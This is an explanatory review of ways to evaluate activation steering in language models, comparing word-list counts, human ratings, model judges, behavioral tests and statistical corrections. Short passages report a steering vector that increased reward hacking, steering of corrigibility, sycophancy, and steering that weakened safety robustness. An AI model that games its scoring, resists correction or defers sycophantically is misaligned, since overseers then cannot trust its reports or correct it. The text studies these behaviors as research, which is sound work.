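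Phrases of agreement are an especially poor sign of deference, because "you're right" is also the proper response to a user who is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy captured agreement in general. When users phrased their questions neutrally, the model was sycophantic in only 5 percent of cases, so there was little to remove. Yet the steering reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30 percent. A count of "you're right" would have fallen, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the drop for a reduction in sycophancy.

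### Emotion without emotion words

A text can convey an emotion without naming it by describing a situation. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short texts of this kind. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them to evoke eight emotions, including rage, grief and admiration, without naming the emotion or using a close synonym. In one text about rage, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Each text has a neutral counterpart with the same characters and a similar length. In the neutral version of this text, the fund has grown by 4 percent and the father adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

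Word counts from the NRC lexicon barely separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones. The lexicon's emotion words made up 6.0 percent of the emotional texts and 7.1 percent of the neutral ones. Negative words were slightly more common in the emotional texts, at 1.3 percent against 0.9 percent. This difference is statistically significant, but in texts of about 80 words it is only one extra negative word in every three texts. The lexicon was also nearly useless for identifying which of the eight emotions a text was about.

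VADER scored the emotional texts as more negative overall, but it was responding to words for events, such as "died" and "wrong". Its scores often had the wrong sign. The median was slightly positive for texts about rage and grief and clearly negative for those about amazement. A trained classifier was better at detecting that the texts were emotional, giving them an average probability of 0.44, against 0.24 for the neutral ones. But it named the right emotion in only 5.2 percent of them, which is below chance, compared with 82.5 percent of texts with emotion words.

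The NRC scores are low partly because Keeman used a word list based on the NRC lexicon to find texts that needed rewriting. The results therefore show that the lexicon can miss emotional writing, but they don't measure how often it does. The study also used texts written by a person and did not test steering. But if steering made a model write about grief this way, an NRC count would probably miss the change.

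Researchers could also use the matched texts to build steering vectors. A vector built from these pairs could not have picked up emotion words from its examples, so a rise in those words under steering would be harder to dismiss as circular. The vector could still have picked up other vocabulary, such as "withdrawal" from the texts about stolen money.

### Choices that change without emotional wording

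Emotion steering can also affect what a model decides. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models toward six emotions, including anger, joy and fear, and had them play economic games. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers removed emotional wording from the options and scored only the choices. In the main experiments, the models wrote out no reasoning, so there were almost no words to count.

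They measured how far steering moved the choices as a share of the possible range:

drift = average of |choice with steering − choice without steering| / (highest option − lowest option)

They also calculated an aligned drift, in which a change counts as positive if it goes in the direction that research on people predicts for that emotion, and as negative if it goes the other way. These are the averages for three of the models, without written reasoning:

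| Model | Drift, emotion vectors | Drift, random vectors | Aligned drift, emotion vectors | Aligned drift, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Steering clearly changed the models' choices, but random vectors changed them about as much as emotion vectors did, so the size of the change is not evidence that emotion was responsible. The direction of the change is better evidence. In Llama 3.2 3B, emotion vectors moved choices in the predicted direction by an average of 7 percent of the range, while random vectors had no such tendency. In Gemma 3 4B, neither kind of vector tended to move choices in the predicted direction. The experiment therefore shows that behavior can change without any change in wording, but it gives only modest support for an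 effect of emotion in particular.

When Lin and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason at length before choosing, emotion words and drift increased together. A word count might have been evidence of drift in this case, but the extra emotion words could also have appeared because the reasoning was longer.

### How a vector can promote words directly

Keeman questions whether a vector that changes both wording and conduct does so through one underlying state. In Keeman's example, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a steering vector for "desperate" that increased reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The vector might act on the model's representation of desperation, on words related to "desperate", or on both.

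The effect on related words can be very direct. A language model has an output vector w for each token, and it scores the token by multiplying w with the final activation. Steering adds αv to the activation h at some layer, and each later layer then makes its own addition. If R(α) is the sum of these later additions, then, as in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026),

final activation = h + αv + R(α)

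Without steering it would be h + R(0). Leaving aside a normalization step at the end, steering therefore changes a token's score by

α(w · v) + w · (R(α) − R(0))

The part α(w · v) is direct promotion. It depends only on how well the steering vector matches the token's output vector, and would be present even if no later layer responded to the steering. The other part contains all the effects that steering has through the later layers.

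Suppose w · v is 0.5 for "glimmer" and α is 4. Direct promotion then adds 2 to the word's score, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4 (e²) if the other scores stay the same. If "glimmer" had a 1 percent chance of coming next in a dreamy passage, its chance rises to about 7 percent. In a recipe, a chance of one in a million rises to about seven in a million, so the word will still almost never appear. Its absence from unrelated texts is therefore weak evidence against direct promotion.

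Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, separated direct promotion from deeper effects in models that solve math problems. They trained a steering vector for one layer at a time, rewarding correct answers. A vector at the last layer can work only by direct promotion, because no later layer can respond to it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its solution with "To". Starting the solution with "To", without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

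Direct promotion can thus change behavior as well as words, because one promoted word at the beginning can lead to a different solution.

Vectors at earlier layers worked differently. Their effects on the final activation were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction), but their similarity to the last-layer vector's effect was only about 0.21. For the second-to-last layer, Sinii and colleagues tried adding the vector after the final layer's processing instead of before it. This reduced the gain in accuracy, so the vector had worked partly through that processing. These vectors were trained for math, and the last-layer vector had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, so the proportions may be quite different for a vector made from contrasting texts.

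The same method would work for word counts. A researcher can add αv after the last layer, where only direct promotion remains, and compare the counts with those from steering at the original layer. If the listed words become equally common in both cases, direct promotion is enough to explain the count. The researcher can then check whether the target behavior also changes in both cases.

### "Shimmer" and the model's activations

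Direct promotion is one of several possible explanations for the results in Zachary Dadfar's *When Models Examine Themselves*. Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and to invent vocabulary for whatever it found. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations for the word "glint" in texts about its own processing and in descriptions of light on a lake.

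There is good evidence that steering made the model use more introspective words. Their density rose from 13.84 to 16.59 per 1,000 characters with a neutral prompt, and from 10.50 to 13.55 with a prompt that told the model it had no inner life. For the neutral prompt, Dadfar left out nine runs that had fallen into repetitive loops.

Dadfar also makes the more ambitious claim that some of these words describe the model's internal state. In 70 pairs of runs, one steered and one unsteered, Dadfar counted "shimmer", "flicker", "glimmer" and "waver", and measured how much the size of the activations varied from token to token. The more this variability increased under steering, the more the count of these words tended to increase (r = 0.36, p = 0.002). Dadfar argues that steering made the activations more variable and that the model's vocabulary reflected this.

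The words were rare, and in most pairs their count changed little or not at all, so the correlation depends on a minority of runs. It was 0.43 without outliers and 0.39 when Dadfar used ranks, so a few extreme runs do not explain it. But changes in variability account for only about 13 percent of the variance in count changes (0.36² = 0.13).

The vector itself could have caused both changes. "Flicker" and "glimmer" are close in meaning to "glint", so the vector may have directly made them more likely. Dadfar also measured the activations at the layer where the vector was added, so steering changed those activations too. If the vector affects some runs more than others, the two changes would be correlated even if the model was not using the words to report its activations.

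The words might also affect the activations, because a model processes each word it writes and the measurements include the tokens of the "shimmer" words themselves. Dadfar found something like this with "surge" and similar words, which correlated with larger peak activations even in texts about ocean waves and financial markets (r = 0.60). In contrast, "loop" words correlated with repetitive activation patterns when the model examined itself (r = 0.44) but not when it described things like roller coasters (r = 0.05), although it used them nine times as often in those descriptions. Dadfar groups "shimmer" with "loop" but reports figures for descriptive texts only for "loop" and "surge".

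Steering can also change the counts by changing how much the model writes, because the counts are raw totals. Dadfar did not adjust for length, arguing that deeper self-examination leads to longer texts. That may be true, but a model can also write more for other reasons. Dadfar used ten common words to check for this problem, but only in unsteered runs.

Finally, Dadfar had 30 possible correlations to choose from for Llama, because there were five groups of words and six activation measures. Dadfar corrected for nine tests, including three on another model, and says that the meaning of the words determined the pairings. Correcting for all 30 by multiplying the p-value by 30 would raise it from 0.002 to 0.06. Dadfar did not preregister the word groups, so readers cannot check how many pairings were serious candidates.

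Some evidence suggests the vector did more than promote a few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, it led to first-person descriptions of experience, while five random vectors led to detached analysis. On tasks such as writing a recipe, it produced almost no introspective words, though merely promoting those words could have the same result.

To help settle the matter, researchers could run the finished steered texts through the unsteered model and measure the variability again. If it still correlated with the number of "shimmer" words, the words themselves could explain the correlation, and there would be no need to assume that the model was reporting on a state that steering had caused. Dadfar explicitly does not claim that such a correspondence, even if it held up, would amount to self-knowledge.

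### The same mismatch in multiple-choice tests

Measures that do not count words can also fail to match behavior. Pres and colleagues used a vector from Panickssery and colleagues to steer Llama 2 7B toward corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change it. The system prompt told the model never to let its user change it. They then asked whether it would authorize a change to its programming that would make it speak more formally. The steered model chose "yes" when the question offered "yes" and "no" as options A and B, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

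The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so success in that format may be partly circular evidence, as a count of words from the steering prompt would be.

This example is one answer to one question in each format, sampled at random, so it shows that results can differ between formats but not how often they do. Pres and colleagues also measured the likelihood of prepared answers to 50 open-ended prompts. For the answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, the vector made uncorrigible answers slightly less likely but did not make corrigible ones more likely.

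They also found a case in which steering had an effect that the text didn't show. They steered the model toward short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It said it preferred "the latter option", but "immediate" had been just as likely as "latter" at that point, at 39 percent. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. The model could easily have given the opposite answer in another sample, so a researcher who read or counted words in only this one would have missed a considerable change.

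Later results are more favorable but still mixed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared ways of computing steering vectors in a Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers scored by GPT-4. The method that Pres and colleagues used for corrigibility did best on most tasks and reached 90 percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility. Multiple-choice tests may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between methods, but the best method can still have a weak effect on open-ended answers.

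Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested seven behaviors in four models. The effects of steering on one set of multiple-choice questions closely predicted its effects on new ones (rank correlation 0.945), but they carried over unevenly to open-ended answers. Raj tested open-ended answers for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination but not for corrigibility, so the study does not show whether the failure Pres and colleagues observed is typical.

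## Human ratings, model judges and behavioral tests

Instead of counting words, researchers can ask people to rate the steered texts, have another language model judge them, or test what the steered model does. Each method can detect changes that a word list misses, but each also has its own errors. Some model judges and automatic answer checks make the same mistakes as word lists.

### What readers notice

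Readers can recognize anger or joy in a text that contains no emotion words, so their ratings are the most direct measure of tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama 3 model toward six emotions and asked 190 people to rate its texts. The vector for each emotion was the average of the activations on Reddit comments expressing that emotion minus the average on other comments. They added this vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Higher strengths often made the text incoherent.

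The researchers used 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. Ten people rated the replies to each prompt. Every participant read 48 texts in random order, one for each combination of emotion and strength, and rated all six emotions and the text's comprehensibility on scales from 0 to 7. The instructions asked which emotions the text conveyed, not which ones the reader felt. The researchers also scored the texts with an automatic emotion classifier:

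| Target emotion | Rating, unsteered | Rating at strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Steering made the target emotion more noticeable in every case except surprise. The separate scales also revealed side effects that a count of anger words would not have shown, since texts steered toward anger seemed more disgusted and sadder. Comprehensibility stayed steady up to a steering strength of about 0.15 and then declined. The joy rating peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and fell at the highest strength.

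Individual readers often disagreed. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. For the five emotions that steering affected, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single reader and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten. The gain from averaging roughly follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one reader and k the number of readers:

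reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, ratings from three readers have a reliability of 0.56, and ratings from ten have 0.81. A steering study with one or two readers per text may therefore have quite noisy labels, even if the readers are careful. For surprise, reliability was only 0.28 even with ten readers. The texts hardly differed in surprise, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean the readers were careless.

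The correlation between the readers' ratings and the classifier's scores averaged 0.776 across the six emotions. Diallo and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic scores can replace human ratings, but each correlation is based on only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Any measure that rises steadily with strength will correlate highly with ratings that do the same, so a count of words that the vector directly promotes could also produce a high correlation. To test whether the classifier can score individual texts, the researchers would have to compare its scores with the ratings text by text at a fixed strength.

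Even the averages show a mismatch for anger. Steering toward anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, but raised its disgust score from 0.2 to over 0.5. The classifier's probabilities for the emotions add up to 1, so a higher score for one leaves less for the others, whereas readers could rate several emotions highly at once.

Human ratings also have limits. These participants knew the study was about emotions and saw 48 replies to the same prompt, so they may have noticed contrasts that someone reading a single reply would miss. Readers also can't tell from the text alone whether a description of a warranty is true or whether an agent did what it reported.

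### How a model judge scores steered text

A model judge can rate thousands of texts that would take people weeks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a scoring scheme that several later steering studies adopted. A judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it incorporates the target concept, how well it relates to the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

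overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. Here is how some invented responses from a model steered toward carrots might score:

| Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question and works in carrots | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions carrots in a clumsy, partly relevant answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
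| Answers well without mentioning carrots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Repeats a sentence about carrots | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A word count would rank the repetitive response first.

The overall score depends on whether researchers combine the scores before or after averaging over responses. If half of the responses mention carrots but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half follow the instruction but don't mention carrots (0, 2, 2), every response has an overall score of 0. But the average scores are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, although no response both mentions carrots and follows the instruction. Yang and colleagues combine the scores for each response first. The overall scores in *MetaSteer* match the harmonic mean of the averages, so they are not directly comparable with theirs, even though both follow the same scheme.

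The concept score alone can resemble a word count. The judge prompt in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* asks whether the concept is present "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". The judge rates each of the three qualities in a separate call, so gibberish isn't penalized in the concept score. This is sensible as long as the study also reports the other two scores. The judge prompt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses a different weakness of word lists by stating that a text can express a concept without using the words of its label.

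On ordinary text, a model judge may be only slightly better than word frequencies at detecting a concept. Wu and colleagues compared various detection methods. They scored each by the probability that it would rate a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. The average was 0.929 for the model judge and 0.914 for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The comparison favored the classifier in some ways, because the classifier learned from 144 labeled examples per concept, while the judge's three-point scale produced many ties. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma models wrote many of those without it, so the word frequencies may partly have revealed which model wrote a text. Still, the result suggests that a word count with weights learned from labeled examples can detect concepts nearly as well as a model judge. The test did not include steered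 text, where the relation between words and concepts may change.

### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Because human labels are expensive, some researchers check one model judge against another. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the output from 72 steering conditions. The conditions combined nine concepts, two ways of finding a vector, two ways of applying it and two Gemma models. The measures of agreement seem to conflict:

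| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's α, raw scores | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's α, rescaled scores | 0.85 |

Krippendorff's α (unrelated to the steering strength α) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was low for the raw scores because Gemini gave higher scores, averaging 0.40 against 0.22. The researchers then subtracted each judge's average from its scores and divided by the judge's standard deviation. This puts both judges on the same scale and makes α nearly identical to the ordinary correlation, so the 0.85 adds little evidence of agreement beyond that correlation.

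The paper describes its ICC as a measure of absolute agreement, but the value matches the version that ignores a constant difference between judges. For two judges, that version follows from the reported F statistic of 8.02:

ICC = (F − 1) / (F + 1) = 7.02 / 9.02 = 0.78

The judges agreed fairly well on which conditions worked better than others, but not on how well each one worked. If a study counted every score above 0.3 as a success, its success rate could depend heavily on the judge. Comparing steered with unsteered text is safer if the same judge scores both and is equally generous to both.

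High agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right. Two judges that checked only for the word "wedding" would agree on every text but be no more accurate than a word count. Real judges may share subtler biases because they are trained on similar data. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless use the judges' scores as ground truth in the rest of their study, where they try to predict how well steering worked from a model's internal signals. Their predictor therefore also learns any errors the judges share.

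Nordfors (2026) partly defends agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy in *The Metanym Game*, a benchmark in which models write analogies and grade each other's. Nordfors gives more weight to judges that agree with the others about factual errors, arguing that the truth is the one thing competent judges of facts have in common. Nordfors does not extend this argument to taste, where "agreement is shared convention", and acknowledges that judges can also share a misunderstanding.

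Whether a text sounds cheerful arguably depends more on human readers' conventions than on fact, so a model judge's agreement with people is better evidence than its agreement with other models.

### Checking a judge against people

For *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people compared 200 steered outputs with their unsteered counterparts and decided whether the steered version showed a reasoning strategy more clearly. The model judge agreed with them 82 percent of the time overall, from 75 percent for planning to 85 percent for two other strategies. Each strategy had only 40 outputs, so the differences between strategies could easily be due to chance. The design is good because it tests the judge on steered text, where its accuracy matters most.

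In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues also compared a judge with human labels. They steered models from one word sense toward a related one, for example from "treasury" toward the financial sense of "bank". Counting the word "bank" would measure success poorly here, because the count would include river banks and miss completions that express the financial sense in other words.

To build the vector, they gave the model lists of clues, as in a guessing game. One list for "bank" was money, finance, teller and account, and the matching list for "treasury" was money, finance, bonds and reserve. They removed clues that were forms of either word, so the vector did not come from the word "bank" itself. This makes the test less circular than one where the prompt word is also on the word list.

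The steered model then completed three kinds of sentences, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 2 how well each completion expressed the target sense. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target word ("bank"), 0.66 for sentences that suggested the related word, and 0.18 for sentences about something else, such as a vaccine appointment. The score of 0.66 is the best evidence of steering because the researchers had selected sentences that a model would usually complete with the suggested word anyway. The score of 1.28 is less surprising because the suggested word was already the target.

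The low score on unrelated sentences shows that the vector did not push "bank" into every context. Perplexity on those sentences rose by only 0.08, so the text stayed about as predictable as before. But the vector could still be promoting the word directly, because direct promotion also has little visible effect where the word is very unlikely.

The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.87 on 200 items. This supports its use for the experiment as a whole, but one overall figure can't show whether the judge was equally accurate on all three kinds of sentences. GPT-4o also wrote the clues and the test sentences, so its associations with each word could have influenced every stage.

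### When judges respond to surface words

A judge that gives extra credit for certain words can confirm a misleading word count. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in a related task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. It compared four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with human assessors. In yes-or-no ratings, the models disagreed with the assessors by rating a passage relevant in 19 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the model and the data, and by rating it irrelevant in only 2 to 11 percent.

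The researchers then added one sentence to passages that both people and models had considered irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words that appear together, which didn't answer the question. Another answered the question without using those words. Yu and colleagues conclude that the judgments can be highly sensitive to surface words, and they cite earlier evidence that judges overrate irrelevant passages stuffed with query words.

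They also found that shortening a passage tended to lower its rating even when the meaning stayed the same, and that lengthening one tended to raise its rating if it had been low. If steering changes the length of a model's answers, a judge's scores may therefore change because of length, as raw word counts do. The judges' confidence was nearly as high for wrong ratings as for right ones, so it was little help in identifying errors.

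The models in this study are small, and stronger judges may make this error less often. Judging whether a text is relevant to a query also differs from judging whether it expresses a concept. But the tasks are similar enough that steering researchers should test their judges for the error. They can insert the target word into unsteered texts without changing the meaning, for example by mentioning a restaurant called Happy Garden in a gloomy letter. If the judge's cheerfulness ratings rise, part of its agreement with the word list comes from a shared error.

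*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar bias in model judges of computer code. They reward clean structure and descriptive comments and give too little weight to defects that appear when the code runs. In one case, a model judge gave 4 points out of 5 and a person gave 2. The paper stresses that this leniency is a consistent error in one direction. Averaging over more texts therefore won't remove it.

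### Scoring what the model does

Researchers can test claims about behavior by scoring the model's answers, its choices or the results of its actions. They might check whether it picks the right option, how much money it offers another player in a game, which tools it uses, or whether its code passes tests. To test whether an agent deletes data, they can give it a copy of a database and check afterwards which records are left, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about the deletion.

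Such a test can still depend on words when a program has to work out what the model answered. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small, unsteered models trivia questions and then challenged their answers, for example with "Are you sure?", to measure how often the models gave up a correct answer. Simply searching the second reply for the correct answer can miss this, because a model that writes "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" has given up "Mars" while still mentioning it.

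When they replaced this search with a model judge that looked for the final answer, the measured rate at which models gave in rose by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. They checked some of the judge's decisions by hand but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels.

Their first attempt with the judge also failed because of string matching. The judge wrote CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the program looked for "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it counted every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the mistake because the results showed an impossible 100 percent initial accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A similar mistake that produced plausible scores could easily go unnoticed.

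Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, use behavioral tests to look for side effects. They steer three models to change harmfulness, bias or hallucination, and then test them on 17 datasets that also cover social behavior, reasoning, honesty and moral and political judgment. Besides the effect on the target, they calculate what they call entanglement, the typical size of the changes on all other datasets:

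entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

Squaring prevents opposite changes from canceling out. If four test scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is 0 but the entanglement is 7.1 points. Steering against hallucination did produce opposite changes, moving one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Social behavior and moral and political judgment changed the most overall. Reasoning changed little, so a study that checked only reasoning tests for side effects would have missed most of them.

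These tests use several scoring methods. Siu and colleagues score multiple-choice answers by searching for the right string, social behavior with model judges, and harmful content with a trained classifier. Results for different behaviors therefore have different kinds of errors, and the reliability of a behavioral benchmark is limited by the reliability of its scoring methods.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) check whether a steering effect survives outside the conditions in which researchers tuned it. They choose one steering strength for each method on separate data and keep it fixed. The method must then pass three tests, or "gates": it must change the target behavior, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when they change the prompt, for example by assigning the model a role or encoding the text.

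On questions about hallucination, the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 7B chat model from 0.58 to 0.84, while another method lowered it to 0.28. Adding a role to the prompt reduced the first method's main control score from 0.78 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the unsteered model on the original questions. In three other models, the same prompt change altered the score by 0.05 or less. The evidence therefore points more to a partial loss of the effect in one model than to a general failure of the method.

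All of the tests in this benchmark use multiple-choice questions, and success in that format does not always carry over to open-ended answers.

A set of tests can also miss a harmful side effect of steering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models did refuse fewer, and they passed the standard checks of general ability and related safety behavior. Only a separate test showed that the steering had also made their safety behavior less robust.

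There is some evidence that ratings of text can predict behavior. *MetaSteer* trains a small set of additional weights instead of adding a fixed vector, and evaluates this method using both ratings of text and choices in social tasks and in games about dividing money. Stronger steering of text tended to accompany stronger steering of choices, so text ratings are a reasonable way to select promising methods for further tests. But this result doesn't show that a change in tone implies a change in choices for any particular target, and it clearly doesn't when the target is praise without deference.

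Behavioral tests are least practical for rare actions. If a model takes a harmful action in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). A researcher who sees no harmful actions before steering and two afterwards therefore has little evidence that steering changed the model's behavior.

### Controls for any measure

Whatever the measure, a researcher needs something to compare the steered output with. Suppose readers rate whether a model's replies are cheerful and whether they are fluent, and a program checks the same model's answers to arithmetic problems. These results are invented:

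| Condition | Cheerful | Fluent | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20% | 98% | 90% |
| Random vector, high strength | 23% | 90% | 84% |
| Steering, low strength | 35% | 96% | 89% |
| Steering, high strength | 60% | 71% | 62% |
| Prompt asking for a cheerful tone | 70% | 98% | 90% |

The unsteered output shows how often the model is cheerful anyway. It should come from the same prompts and decoding settings as the steered output, and raters should see both kinds of text in random order without knowing which is which.

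The random vector shows what happens when the researcher disturbs the activations without aiming at cheerfulness. It has to be as large as the steering vector, since a smaller one would disturb the model less. To match them, the researcher multiplies the random vector r by the ratio of their lengths:

r′ = r × (length of v / length of r)

A single random vector may happen to have an unusual effect, so it is better to use many. If k of n random vectors change the score at least as much as steering does, then

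p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 19 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 it is 0.01.

Purely random vectors may be too weak a control, because they probably don't resemble anything the model normally represents. For a stricter control, Yang and colleagues randomly divide the training examples into two groups and calculate a steering vector from those. This vector comes from the same texts but has no systematic relation to the target. It will usually be short, since most differences between random groups cancel out, so researchers should rescale it too. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues compare their vector with one of equal length made directly from the model's representations of the words. The comparison vector scored 0.43, while theirs scored 1.28, and it damaged the text much more.

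The prompting baseline shows whether the measure can detect the behavior and whether steering has a practical advantage. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, prompting had an average overall score of 0.894, compared with 0.239 for steering with a simple difference of averages. Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than their best prompting method without more side effects. However, the method in *MetaSteer* scored higher than prompting in all six models tested. Steering can be scientifically interesting even when prompting works better, but the comparison shows how large its effect is relative to that of prompting.

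Testing several strengths shows how both the effect and the damage change as steering gets stronger. In the invented results, the high strength produces far more cheerful replies, but many answers are no longer fluent or correct. If a study reported only the first column, the high strength would look like the best setting. Researchers who pick a strength after seeing the scores should evaluate it on new prompts. Wu and colleagues choose the strength on half of their instructions and report the score on the other half.

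The arithmetic problems serve as unrelated prompts, on which steering for cheerfulness should change little. Prompts from several areas are better than prompts from one, because the models in *SteeringSafety* kept their reasoning ability while other behavior changed. Each condition, including the random vectors, also needs a fluency score. If steering and a random vector reduce fluency by different amounts, the researcher can compare them at strengths where fluency is about equal. A difference in the target score is then less likely to be due only to how much each one damaged the text.

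## Checking and correcting a word count with hand-labelled samples

A word count can support a claim about behavior if people also label a few hundred of the texts. A program can still score thousands of completions with the word list, and the labels show how often those scores are wrong. If people can't judge the behavior from the text, such as whether an agent deleted a database, the labels can come from a behavioral test instead.

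### Labelling the sample

The first step is to define the target behavior without referring to particular words. For refusal, the definition could be "the response withholds the help the user asked for". If it were "the response says that it cannot help", labellers would look for the same phrases as the word list and miss the same soft refusals. The definition should also settle difficult cases, such as partial answers and apologies followed by help. Unreadable text needs its own label, because labellers may otherwise disagree about whether it is a refusal.

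The researcher then draws a random sample from every condition and every steering strength, including texts without hits, and shuffles the texts so that labellers don't know which ones come from the steered model. The hits shouldn't be marked either. In medical trials, assessors who knew the patients' treatment exaggerated its effect by 27 to 68 percent, according to reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a meta-analysis, also finds exaggeration but rates the certainty of the evidence as only low to moderate. Labellers may still recognize strongly steered texts by their repetitions, so the researcher can ask them to guess the condition afterwards and report how often they were right.

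At least two people should label the same texts independently. Suppose two labellers each find 60 refusals among 200 texts and agree on 52 refusals and 132 other texts. They agree on 92 percent, but chance alone would produce 58 percent agreement (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.81

The researcher should report agreement for each condition, since steered text may contain more borderline cases.

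The labels then give the precision and recall of the word list in each condition. Take the invented experiment in which steering raised the true refusal rate from 30 to 50 percent while the phrase list reported 27.5 percent both times. A sample of 200 texts per condition that matched these rates exactly would look like this:

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with a hit | 48 | 50 |
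| Refusals without a hit | 12 | 50 |
| Other texts with a hit | 7 | 5 |
| Other texts without a hit | 133 | 95 |
| Precision | 87% | 91% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |

A researcher who read only the hits would have seen precision rise slightly and concluded that the word list worked at least as well on steered text. To see the fall in recall, the researcher would also have had to read the texts without hits.

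### Two ways to correct the count

One correction solves the error formula for the true rate π. If q is the rate that the list reports, then

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the unsteered text this gives 0.225/0.75, or 30 percent, and for the steered text 0.225/0.45, or 50 percent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula fails when the denominator is zero, because the test is then as likely to flag healthy people as sick ones (*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula works equally well for word lists, because it requires only a yes-or-no score for each text.

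The other correction doesn't need recall or specificity. The researcher scores each labelled text 1 or 0 by hand and 1 or 0 by the list, and averages the difference:

corrected rate = list's rate over all texts + average of (human label − list's label) in the labelled sample

In the unsteered sample, the list missed 12 refusals and flagged 7 other texts, so the average gap is (12 − 7)/200, or +2.5 percentage points. In the steered sample, the gap is (50 − 5)/200, or +22.5 points. Adding these gaps to 27.5 percent gives 30 and 50 percent again.

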